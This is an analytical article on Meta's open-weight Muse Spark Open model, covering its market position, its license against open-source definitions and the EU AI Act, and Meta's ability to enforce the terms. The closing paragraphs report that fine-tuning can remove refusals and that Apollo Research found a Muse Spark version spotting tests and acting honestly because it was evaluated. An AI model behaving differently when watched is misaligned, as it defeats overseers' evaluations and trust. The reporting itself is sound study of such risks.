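Muse Spark Open may still be level with Ergo in general ability. Cornelißen gives Ergo 38 on the Intelligence Index, one point less than Meta's model had in October. But scores from different months aren't always comparable. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gave Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58, while Meta's table lists Qwen3.8 at 40, so Artificial Analysis has probably changed the scale at least once.

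Lambert's judgment that Muse Spark Open was clearly the strongest American open model was reasonable in October, but it no longer holds for coding. Meta's position with hosts is also weaker, because hosts that serve cautious American customers now have an alternative if Amazon's terms suit them.

### When a buyer would still choose Muse Spark Open

For a company that runs the model privately and has no objection to Chinese models, GLM 5.3 looks like the better choice for code. At 753 billion parameters, it needs slightly less memory than Muse Spark Open, and its license imposes almost no conditions on such a company. However, Muse Spark Open cost less than half as much per task in the Artificial Analysis tests, so it is cheaper for some work.

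Many American companies have no such objection. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use. Fortune (2026) reported that the delivery company DoorDash gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6 and the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its own agent.

Others avoid Chinese models because of government rules, customers' demands or fear of future restrictions. A license that requires a contract adds to that fear, as the blog Interconnected explains. The lawyer and former official Peter Harrell has argued that it is unclear whether the government could stop a US host from simply downloading weights, because a court might treat the download as a transfer of information, which the law protects. But a host that signs an agreement with Moonshot is clearly doing business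 with a Chinese company. If the US put Moonshot on a sanctions list, or the Commerce Department blocked such transactions on security grounds, the host might have to drop Kimi K3 at once.

A US host that signs with Meta doesn't run that risk, which gives Muse Spark Open an advantage over Kimi K3 even though the revenue limits are the same. This matters much less to a bank that runs its own copy, since it doesn't need a contract with Meta or Moonshot.

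Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models, even though such restrictions would help Meta. In the August essay, he argued that they would leave people with worse AI and that the US should instead remove hurdles for American developers, such as limits on training data.

Armed forces, defense contractors and power grid operators are among the buyers with the strongest reasons to avoid Chinese models. But Meta's license prohibits using its model for much of their work, so unless Meta grants them separate terms, they would have to consider Ergo, Nemotron or Mistral Large 4.

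For civilian buyers who want an American model, Ergo is the stronger candidate for pure coding work. But Ergo accepts only text, while Muse Spark Open also takes images, audio and video. An insurer that wants an agent to assess photos of damaged cars, or a software company whose agent has to check screenshots of its app, has good reason to prefer Meta's model. Muse Spark Open also has fewer active parameters, 42 billion against 55 billion, so it should generate text somewhat faster on the same hardware at the same precision.

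A buyer with a rule against Chinese technology should also ask how an American model was trained. Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for Inkling, according to Fortune. A rule that covers only the publisher of the weights would allow Inkling, but one that covers training data might not.

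## Whether the release counts as open source, by definition and in EU law

Muse Spark Open isn't open source under either of the Open Source Initiative's definitions, and it almost certainly doesn't qualify for the EU's exemption for open-source models. The license may make little difference in the EU, though, because the exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models, and Muse Spark Open probably counts as one under EU law.

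### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative has judged software licenses against its Open Source Definition since 1998. Two of the definition's ten conditions matter most here. A license must not discriminate against any person or group, and it must not restrict the software's use in any field, such as business or genetic research.

The revenue limit breaks both conditions. A host with $21 million in revenue needs Meta's consent to do what a host with $19 million can do without it, and the limit applies to only one line of business. The ban on military and critical infrastructure uses also breaks the second condition.

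The definition makes no exception for good causes, so it rules out even a military ban that many developers would support on ethical grounds. Developers disagree about which causes are good. If one excluded armies, another excluded oil companies and a third excluded fertility clinics, nobody in any of those fields could use a program that combined their code.

The limit on hosts has a precedent in ordinary software. In 2018 the database company MongoDB adopted a license that required cloud companies selling its database as a service to publish the code of the whole service. The Open Source Initiative doesn't accept that license as open source. Meta's limit is stricter in one respect, because a large host can't satisfy it by publishing anything.

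The required "Built with Muse Spark Open" label is probably acceptable. The Open Source Initiative has approved a license that requires programs to display a credit on screen, so an attribution requirement alone doesn't disqualify a license.

The terms that Riley reports keep the release from meeting the Open Source Definition. Fernandez notes that the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognize the Muse Model License, but this alone proves little, since a new license can meet the definition's conditions before anyone submits it for approval.

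### The Open Source AI Definition

The older definition relies on a program having source code that people can read and edit. A model's weights reveal little about how the developer made them. The Open Source Initiative therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

It requires the freedoms to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must also supply what people need to exercise these freedoms:

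- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- the weights, under terms that preserve the four freedoms

The developer has to describe all of the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, but doesn't have to release the data itself, which may be private or belong to others.

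| Requirement | Does Muse Spark Open meet it? | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose | No, because of the revenue limit and the banned uses | License |
| Study | Partly: people can inspect the weights, but not how Meta produced them | Unpublished material |
| Modify | Partly: fine-tuning is free, but not for the banned uses, and the training code is missing | Both |
| Share for any purpose | No, if recipients face the same restrictions | License |
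| Data information | No, going by Meta's announcement | Unpublished material |
| Code to run the model | Yes, in open-source software such as vLLM | – |
| Code that Meta used to train it | No, going by Meta's announcement | Unpublished material |
| Weights under free terms | No | License |

TorchTitan doesn't fill the gap in the training code, because Meta hasn't provided the full set of programs and settings that produced the weights.

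For the release to count as open source, Meta would have to change the license and publish the missing data information and training code. Apache 2.0 would meet both definitions, but switching to it would not supply the missing material. If Meta published all its data and code but kept the present license, a large host would still need permission.

### The dispute over the word "open"

Meta's announcement accurately calls the model "open-weight" throughout. The PyTorch team was less careful in its post, which recommended the model as an open source choice for safety and said that Meta loves open source. Alexandr Wang also used the term loosely. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", but Meta didn't open-source this weaker model either.

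The PyTorch team's phrase is particularly misleading because it concerns safety. A reader could take "open source" to mean that outsiders can check how Meta made the model safe. Outsiders can test the model's behavior, but Meta's announcement doesn't offer the examples or code used in the added safety training.

The best argument for a strict definition of open source is that it saves people from having to check each license. A programmer who sees that a component is open source knows she can put it in a product, sell the product and grow her business without asking the owner. If the term also covered licenses with a revenue limit, she would have to read the license of every component, and a product built from 30 components might come with 30 sets of exceptions.

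SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research center, lists licenses that fail the Open Source Definition as an example of "open-washing", or presenting something as more open than it is. SciLifeLab's slides also discuss the Model Openness Framework, which grades a release by which components the developer has published under open licenses. Grading is fairer to a developer who publishes only some components, but it wouldn't help Meta much because the weights, the main component here, don't have an open license.

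Defenders of the release usually reply that free use matters more than the label. A student, a hospital or a furniture chain can download and adapt the model without paying, and most such users will never sell hosted access. These defenders see people who reject the release as purists who prefer an ideal license to a useful model.

The Open Source AI Definition's requirement for data information strengthens this reply. Few leading developers describe their training data in enough detail to meet it, so the definition excludes even many models with an MIT or Apache 2.0 license. Meta publicly disagreed with the definition when it came out. Some free software developers objected that it was too lenient, because it doesn't require the training data itself.

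But the reply supports Meta's decision to release the model, not its use of the term "open source". Meta already uses the accurate term "open-weight". The case for calling the release open source is therefore weak, even if the license terms are generous.

AI models have no standard license. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* criticizes most model-specific licenses as too complex, too restrictive or legally ambiguous, and also criticizes the lack of a consistent definition of "open" for models. It promotes OpenMDW, a single license designed to cover a model's weights, code, data and documentation. Meta's PyTorch team announced Muse Spark Open, which has a custom license, on the same website.

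### What EU law requires of Meta

In the EU, whether a model counts as open source has legal consequences. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Muse Spark Open would pass that threshold after training on about 400 billion tokens, a small amount for a model of its size.

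Meta is the provider, not Hugging Face, because a company that uploads its model to someone else's website remains responsible for it. Charging nothing for the download doesn't change this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties:

1. Keep technical documentation about the model and its training for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
2. Give companies that build the model into their products the information they need about it.
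3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The exemption for free and open-source models removes the first, second and fifth requirements. It leaves the copyright policy and the summary in place because, as the Commission points out, an open license reveals little about the training data.

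Meta published a summary of this kind for the original Muse Spark. In July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab scored it 54% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. The section on user data scored well, but the section on synthetic and other data got 16% for transparency and zero for usefulness. These scores are one group's judgment, but a summary with such gaps falls far short of what the Open Source AI Definition requires.

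A provider can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. A company that then put the model into a product for the EU market would become the provider instead. Meta's Llama 4 policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, might not have been enough to avoid the duties, because its EU exclusion didn't apply to end users.

### Whether the license qualifies for the exemption

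The Act requires a license under which people can freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, a license that leaves out any one of these rights fails. The guidelines come close to describing Meta's revenue limit in three places:

- They disqualify licenses that demand separate commercial terms for specific uses.
- They disqualify limits based on the scale of use, such as a number of monthly users.
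- They count it as monetization, which also rules out the exemption, if a provider allows free academic use but charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale.

The first example in the guidelines covers Meta's limit, because a large host needs a separate agreement for one specific use. This holds even if Meta argues that the limit depends on revenue, not users, and leaves academic and most commercial use free. Under the guidelines, the provider also must not use its intellectual property to restrict use or charge for it, though it may require attribution or similar terms for further distribution.

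The license's use restrictions are more likely to be acceptable under EU law than under the Open Source Definition. The Commission accepts safety restrictions if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory and cover uses that pose a significant risk. A ban on letting the model control a power station could meet that standard, but a ban on military use that extended to routine tasks such as scheduling dental appointments probably wouldn't.

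| Feature of the release | Open Source Definition | Open Source AI Definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue limit on hosts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Military and infrastructure bans | Fail | Fail | May pass if narrow |
| Label on products | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| No training code | Not a test of the license | Fails | Doesn't matter |
| No detailed data information | Not a test of the license | Fails | Doesn't matter for the exemption |

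The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission enforces these duties and will follow its own guidelines, so a provider that relied on a looser reading would take a considerable risk.

### Systemic risk and the missing compute figure

Even a perfect license wouldn't exempt a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta hasn't disclosed the figure for Muse Spark Open, but the number of active parameters allows an estimate. At six calculations per active parameter for each token, the model would reach the threshold after

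10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout, a much smaller model from 2025, on about that many tokens. Text, images, audio and video all add tokens, and the Act also counts computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Muse Spark Open is therefore probably above the Act's threshold, though a shorter training run could have kept it below.

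A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Meta could point out that it considers Muse Spark Open less capable than Muse Wonder. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and Muse Spark Open shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called version 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta would therefore have trouble convincing the Commission that the shared base model is far behind the most advanced ones.

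The added safety training wouldn't take the model out of the systemic-risk class either, because the Commission counts such measures as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The duties also continue to apply while the Commission considers a provider's objections.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download, but the other duties still apply to open-weight models.

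The license and the risk class together determine what Meta owes:

| License | No systemic risk | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Model License | All five ordinary duties | All five, plus the systemic-risk duties |
| Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and training summary only | All five, plus the systemic-risk duties |

The model is probably in the systemic-risk class, in which case Meta gave up nothing under the AI Act by choosing a restrictive license. That would also weaken Constantin's suggestion that the exemption rewards Meta for opening a weaker model and keeping the best one closed. Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 license, fits the exemption much better. With 30 billion parameters, it would need at least 56 trillion training tokens to pass the threshold by the same formula, not counting computation by the larger model used to train it.

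Muse Spark Open's lack of an exemption helps European developers. A French software company that builds on the model, for example, can expect Meta to document its abilities, limits and training data. The company has no right to this documentation for the smaller model, Muse Glimmer, if that model is exempt.

### When a company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider

A company that modifies Muse Spark Open takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company can't know or estimate how much computation the original training used, the Commission's guidelines substitute a fixed figure based on the model's risk class.

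| Class of the original model | Computation that makes the modifier a provider | Training tokens needed | Cost at Tinker's lower price for Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 13 trillion | About $74 million |
| No systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | About 130 billion | About $740,000 |

The games studio that fine-tunes on 100 million tokens uses 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of even the lower figure. The larger reinforcement learning run described earlier, with 5.1 billion tokens, would use about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 5% of that figure, including the compute for generating the model's attempts. Compression without further training, like Unsloth's, adds almost no compute.

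Even a fine-tuning run that uses little computation could teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which might change its systemic risk a great deal. The one-third computation test is only "indicative", so the Commission could still treat whoever did this as a provider, but a developer can't tell from the guidelines how likely that is.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

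### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before that date, but Meta can't use the extra time for Muse Spark Open because it launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the release. Constantin reports that it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and demand evaluations. Meta earned roughly $200 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $6 billion. Meta declined to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for these duties, so it has to show another way that it complies.

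Enforcement may still be slow, because the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and Muse Spark Open is one of many models they could examine.

The EU also amended the Act this year through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council of the EU gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes delays to some requirements, lighter duties for smaller organizations and new restrictions on AI-made intimate images. The legal scholar Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they mainly bought time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

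The reported delays don't help Meta, because they cover high-risk uses of AI, not the models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028. A company that uses Muse Spark Open to screen job applicants in Germany has another year to prepare for the high-risk rules. If its product also chats with the applicants, the company already has to tell them they are talking to an AI.

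## Whether Meta can enforce the terms after download

Meta has a realistic chance of enforcing the revenue limit against a large American host, which it can easily find and sue. It can do little about a private user who breaks the terms, because it probably won't find out and can't take the copy back. Lambert calls the license "unproven in court" and expects many users to ignore it while Meta pursues only flagrant violations.

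Lambert also reports terms that Riley's summary left out. The license permits internal research and applications, so the furniture chain can run the model for its own programmers. But the label, the revenue limit and the acceptable use policy also apply to derivative models and the model's outputs. A start-up that trains a small model on 100,000 of Muse Spark Open's solutions may therefore have to follow Meta's terms, and Lambert considers it legally unclear whether such training is safe.

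Lambert says the revenue limit is $20 million a month, but Riley says it is $20 million over 12 months. A host that earns between $20 million and $240 million a year would need to check the clause itself to know whether it exceeds the limit.

### Whether copyright covers the weights

Copyright in the model's weights is in doubt because copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture because the applicant had named a computer program as its only author. Meta has a stronger claim, since its engineers chose the model's design, training data and rewards. But an optimization algorithm, rather than an engineer, set the values of the model's 816 billion weights.

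Nobody can perceive anything expressive in a list of weights. The weights are functional, and copyright doesn't protect methods or systems. Meta could compare its engineers to a photographer, who owns a photo without placing each speck of color, but the comparison is weak because a photographer has a picture in mind and people can see the result. The cost of training doesn't help Meta either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone listings, that effort alone doesn't earn copyright.

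Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford similarly argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright mostly doesn't cover weights or outputs, which leaves it unclear whether there is anything to license. No court appears to have decided whether copyright covers weights.

Meta has claimed copyright in its models before. Its *Llama 3.2 Community License* required anyone who distributed copies to include a notice reading "Copyright © Meta Platforms, Inc." But the notice doesn't give Meta a copyright if the law doesn't grant one. Trade secret law, which companies use to protect unpublished weights, no longer protects them once they are public.

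Even if copyright covers the weights, not every breach of the license would infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), World of Warcraft players had broken the game's rules by using a program that played for them. The court held that this breached a contract but didn't infringe copyright, because the rule had nothing to do with copying. A court could view Meta's ban on military use the same way. Uploading copies without permission is more likely to infringe, because it does involve copying.

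### Whether a contract is enough

A contract can protect material that copyright doesn't, as *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) shows. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings cheaply to consumers and charged businesses more. Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. The court assumed that copyright didn't cover the listings but still enforced the license against him. Meta similarly charges most users nothing and wants more from companies that resell.

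In the same ruling, the court observed a limit to enforcing the license as a contract, which is that it wouldn't bind someone who found a copy of the disc on the street. An engineer who gets Muse Spark Open on a hard drive from a friend is in much the same position, at least if he has never seen the license.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* states that anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy. That statement is weak evidence that a person who never read the policy agreed to it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a court refused to hold users to terms that they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. The log-in step on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence of agreement.

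US federal copyright law is a further obstacle because it overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for breach of its terms of use, alleging that Google had copied its transcriptions. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because a promise not to copy was too similar to copyright. Meta's rules on sharing copies are the most vulnerable to this argument. Meta has a better chance of enforcing a promise to sign an agreement before selling hosted access, or to keep the model out of weapons, because these promises cover more than copying.

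Meta's position against a particular user therefore depends on two facts:

| | The user accepted the license | The user got the files elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright covers the weights | Meta can sue for breach of contract, and for infringement if the breach involves copying | Meta can sue for unlicensed copying |
| Copyright doesn't cover the weights | Meta can sue for breach of contract, unless federal law overrides the claim | Meta probably has no claim |

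### Whether Meta would notice a breach

A host has to advertise to get customers, so Meta can look up who offers Muse Spark Open on OpenRouter in a few minutes. A private company's revenue is harder to learn, but a host that claims to serve thousands of businesses gives Meta reason to ask about its revenue, and a court can order the host to produce its accounts.

The label is also easy to check in products that say which model they use. But Lambert writes that almost no one complies with the similar rules for Llama and Kimi. Meta could have found many of these breaches with a search engine, so it has probably decided that they aren't worth pursuing.

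Private use is harder to detect. If a defense contractor runs the model on a server without an internet connection, Meta will learn of it only if an employee discloses it or the contractor publishes something. For Llama 3, Meta gave an address for reporting violations, but this could only help if someone knew of a breach and was willing to report it.

Meta can often identify a modified copy if the developer publishes the weights. If the developer used a LoRA adapter, subtracting Meta's original weights from the modified ones leaves the adapter's B · A. With the adapter size used earlier, every row of this difference is a mixture of the same 16 rows. The difference between two separately trained models would almost never have this pattern. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce it either, but it usually changes the weights only slightly, so the modified model remains recognizably similar to the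 original.

If the developer offers only an API, Meta has to judge from the model's answers whether it is based on Muse Spark Open. Shared quirks can suggest that one model was copied from another. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, and the Chinese developers of MiniCPM showed that it shared their model's structure and an unusual skill, reading ancient characters on bamboo slips. The students apologized and withdrew it. A small model trained on Muse Spark Open's outputs would be harder to trace, because it would have its own weights and might copy only one narrow skill.

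Ordinary companies may worry less about Meta than about their own customers and investors. Banks often ask software sellers to promise that they have the rights to every component, and a company buying a start-up will have lawyers check the start-up's licenses. If the start-up has broken Meta's terms, it then has to admit the breach or lie in a contract, even if Meta has never heard of the start-up.

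### The Chinese military researchers who used Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records so it could gather intelligence and help with operational decisions.

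Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its policy for Llama. It also said that a single outdated American model was irrelevant next to China's own investment in AI. Meta couldn't delete the researchers' copy, and it doesn't appear to have sued anyone. A lawsuit against institutes of a foreign army would have had little chance of success.

The breach became public because the researchers described their work in an academic paper. A military laboratory that didn't publish would have left no such evidence. ChatBIT may have had little military value, since 100,000 records is a small amount of training data. The case is therefore better evidence about enforcement than about the danger of open weights.

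A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. Meta could exempt American users from the military ban because it wrote the policy, but it had no comparable way to enforce the ban in China.

### What Meta could do about a breach

Meta's simplest step is to end the user's license. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Llama Community License Agreement*, Llama 3's terms let Meta terminate the license for any breach and require the user to delete the model at once. If the Muse license has a similar clause, termination would seriously disrupt a company that built its main product on the model. But termination doesn't disable the model, so a user willing to ignore the law can keep running it.

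Meta could also sue for damages. Suppose a host earned $5 million from the model without an agreement, and Meta could show that it normally takes 20% of such revenue. Meta's loss would be $1 million, which might not cover the cost of the lawsuit. Damages for a missing label or a forbidden military project would be harder to calculate, because neither costs Meta much revenue.

Copyright would offer more in principle, but US law caps damages without proof of loss at $150,000 per work, and the weights would probably count as one work. Meta would also have to register the weights with the Copyright Office before suing, and the Office might object that no human wrote them. For a host, the greater threat is a court order to stop offering the model, since it could quickly lose customers.

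Meta can send Hugging Face or GitHub a takedown request for copies published there. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that removes the material promptly avoids liability for hosting it. The person who uploaded the files can object, and the website then has to restore them in 10 to 14 business days unless Meta sues. The procedure covers only copyright claims, so the same doubt about whether copyright covers weights applies here. But most uploaders won't hire a lawyer to argue that it doesn't, and a website can also remove files under its own rules.

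Takedowns don't work well once many people have a copy. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of the first Llama model. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download from other users' computers instead of a central website. Meta had GitHub remove a program that helped people get the files, but the torrent kept circulating. Muse Spark Open is much larger, which makes casual copying slower, but Meta itself has published it on four platforms.

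Meta has more influence over companies that want something else from it. For example, it can refuse a host early access to the next model without having to prove anything in court. The seven launch hosts therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Meta, and they probably carry a large share of the model's public traffic. Henderson and Lemley found that model developers had suspended some accounts under such terms, but none had sued to enforce them. With open weights, there is no account to suspend unless the user runs the model through a host.

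### Why Meta also relies on the model's training

Because the license can't stop a determined user, Meta tries to make the model refuse dangerous requests. It credited the first Muse Spark's refusals in high-risk areas to filtering the training data, safety training, and guardrails around the model, such as filters on requests and answers. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the guardrails, so the open version's extra safety training has to work "without system guardrails", as PyTorch puts it.

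The extra training seems to have reduced the model's ability only slightly. Lambert estimates a drop of one point on the Artificial Analysis index compared with Muse Spark 1.2, though some observers suspected that the training had damaged the model. The model card, as Lambert quotes it, still recommends adding guardrails suited to the particular use. A company that puts the model in a public chat app has reason to follow this advice, since Meta doesn't treat the training alone as sufficient.

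Meta also reports that the model met the release thresholds of its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks. A similarly named document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of human control over an AI system. Meta's announcement says the results show "strong safeguards" but gives no scores, and refers readers to the model card for details. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", but it doesn't appear to have come out as of early December, seven weeks later.

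That report matters because Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that an earlier, closed version reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released version 1.1 because several layers of safeguards together lowered the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Muse Spark Open comes from the later version 1.2, which is probably at least as capable, and its users can remove some of those layers. The full report should therefore explain how much protection remains without the guardrails, and how much remains after someone fine-tunes the model to stop refusing. Such fine-tuning has weakened the safety training of other open-weight models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this as a general problem.

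No outside safety test of Muse Spark Open appears to be public, though there are public tests of the closed versions. Irregular, a security company that worked with Meta, gave the first Muse Spark six hard or expert-level hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of them at least once but couldn't carry out a complete multi-step attack. Irregular later tested version 1.1 as well. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the first version's remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, a service that Meta controls.

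Good behavior in tests may also be misleading. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that a near-launch version of the first Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. If the open version does the same, it could behave worse in ordinary use than in tests. Meta could then train and publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the old one could keep using it.
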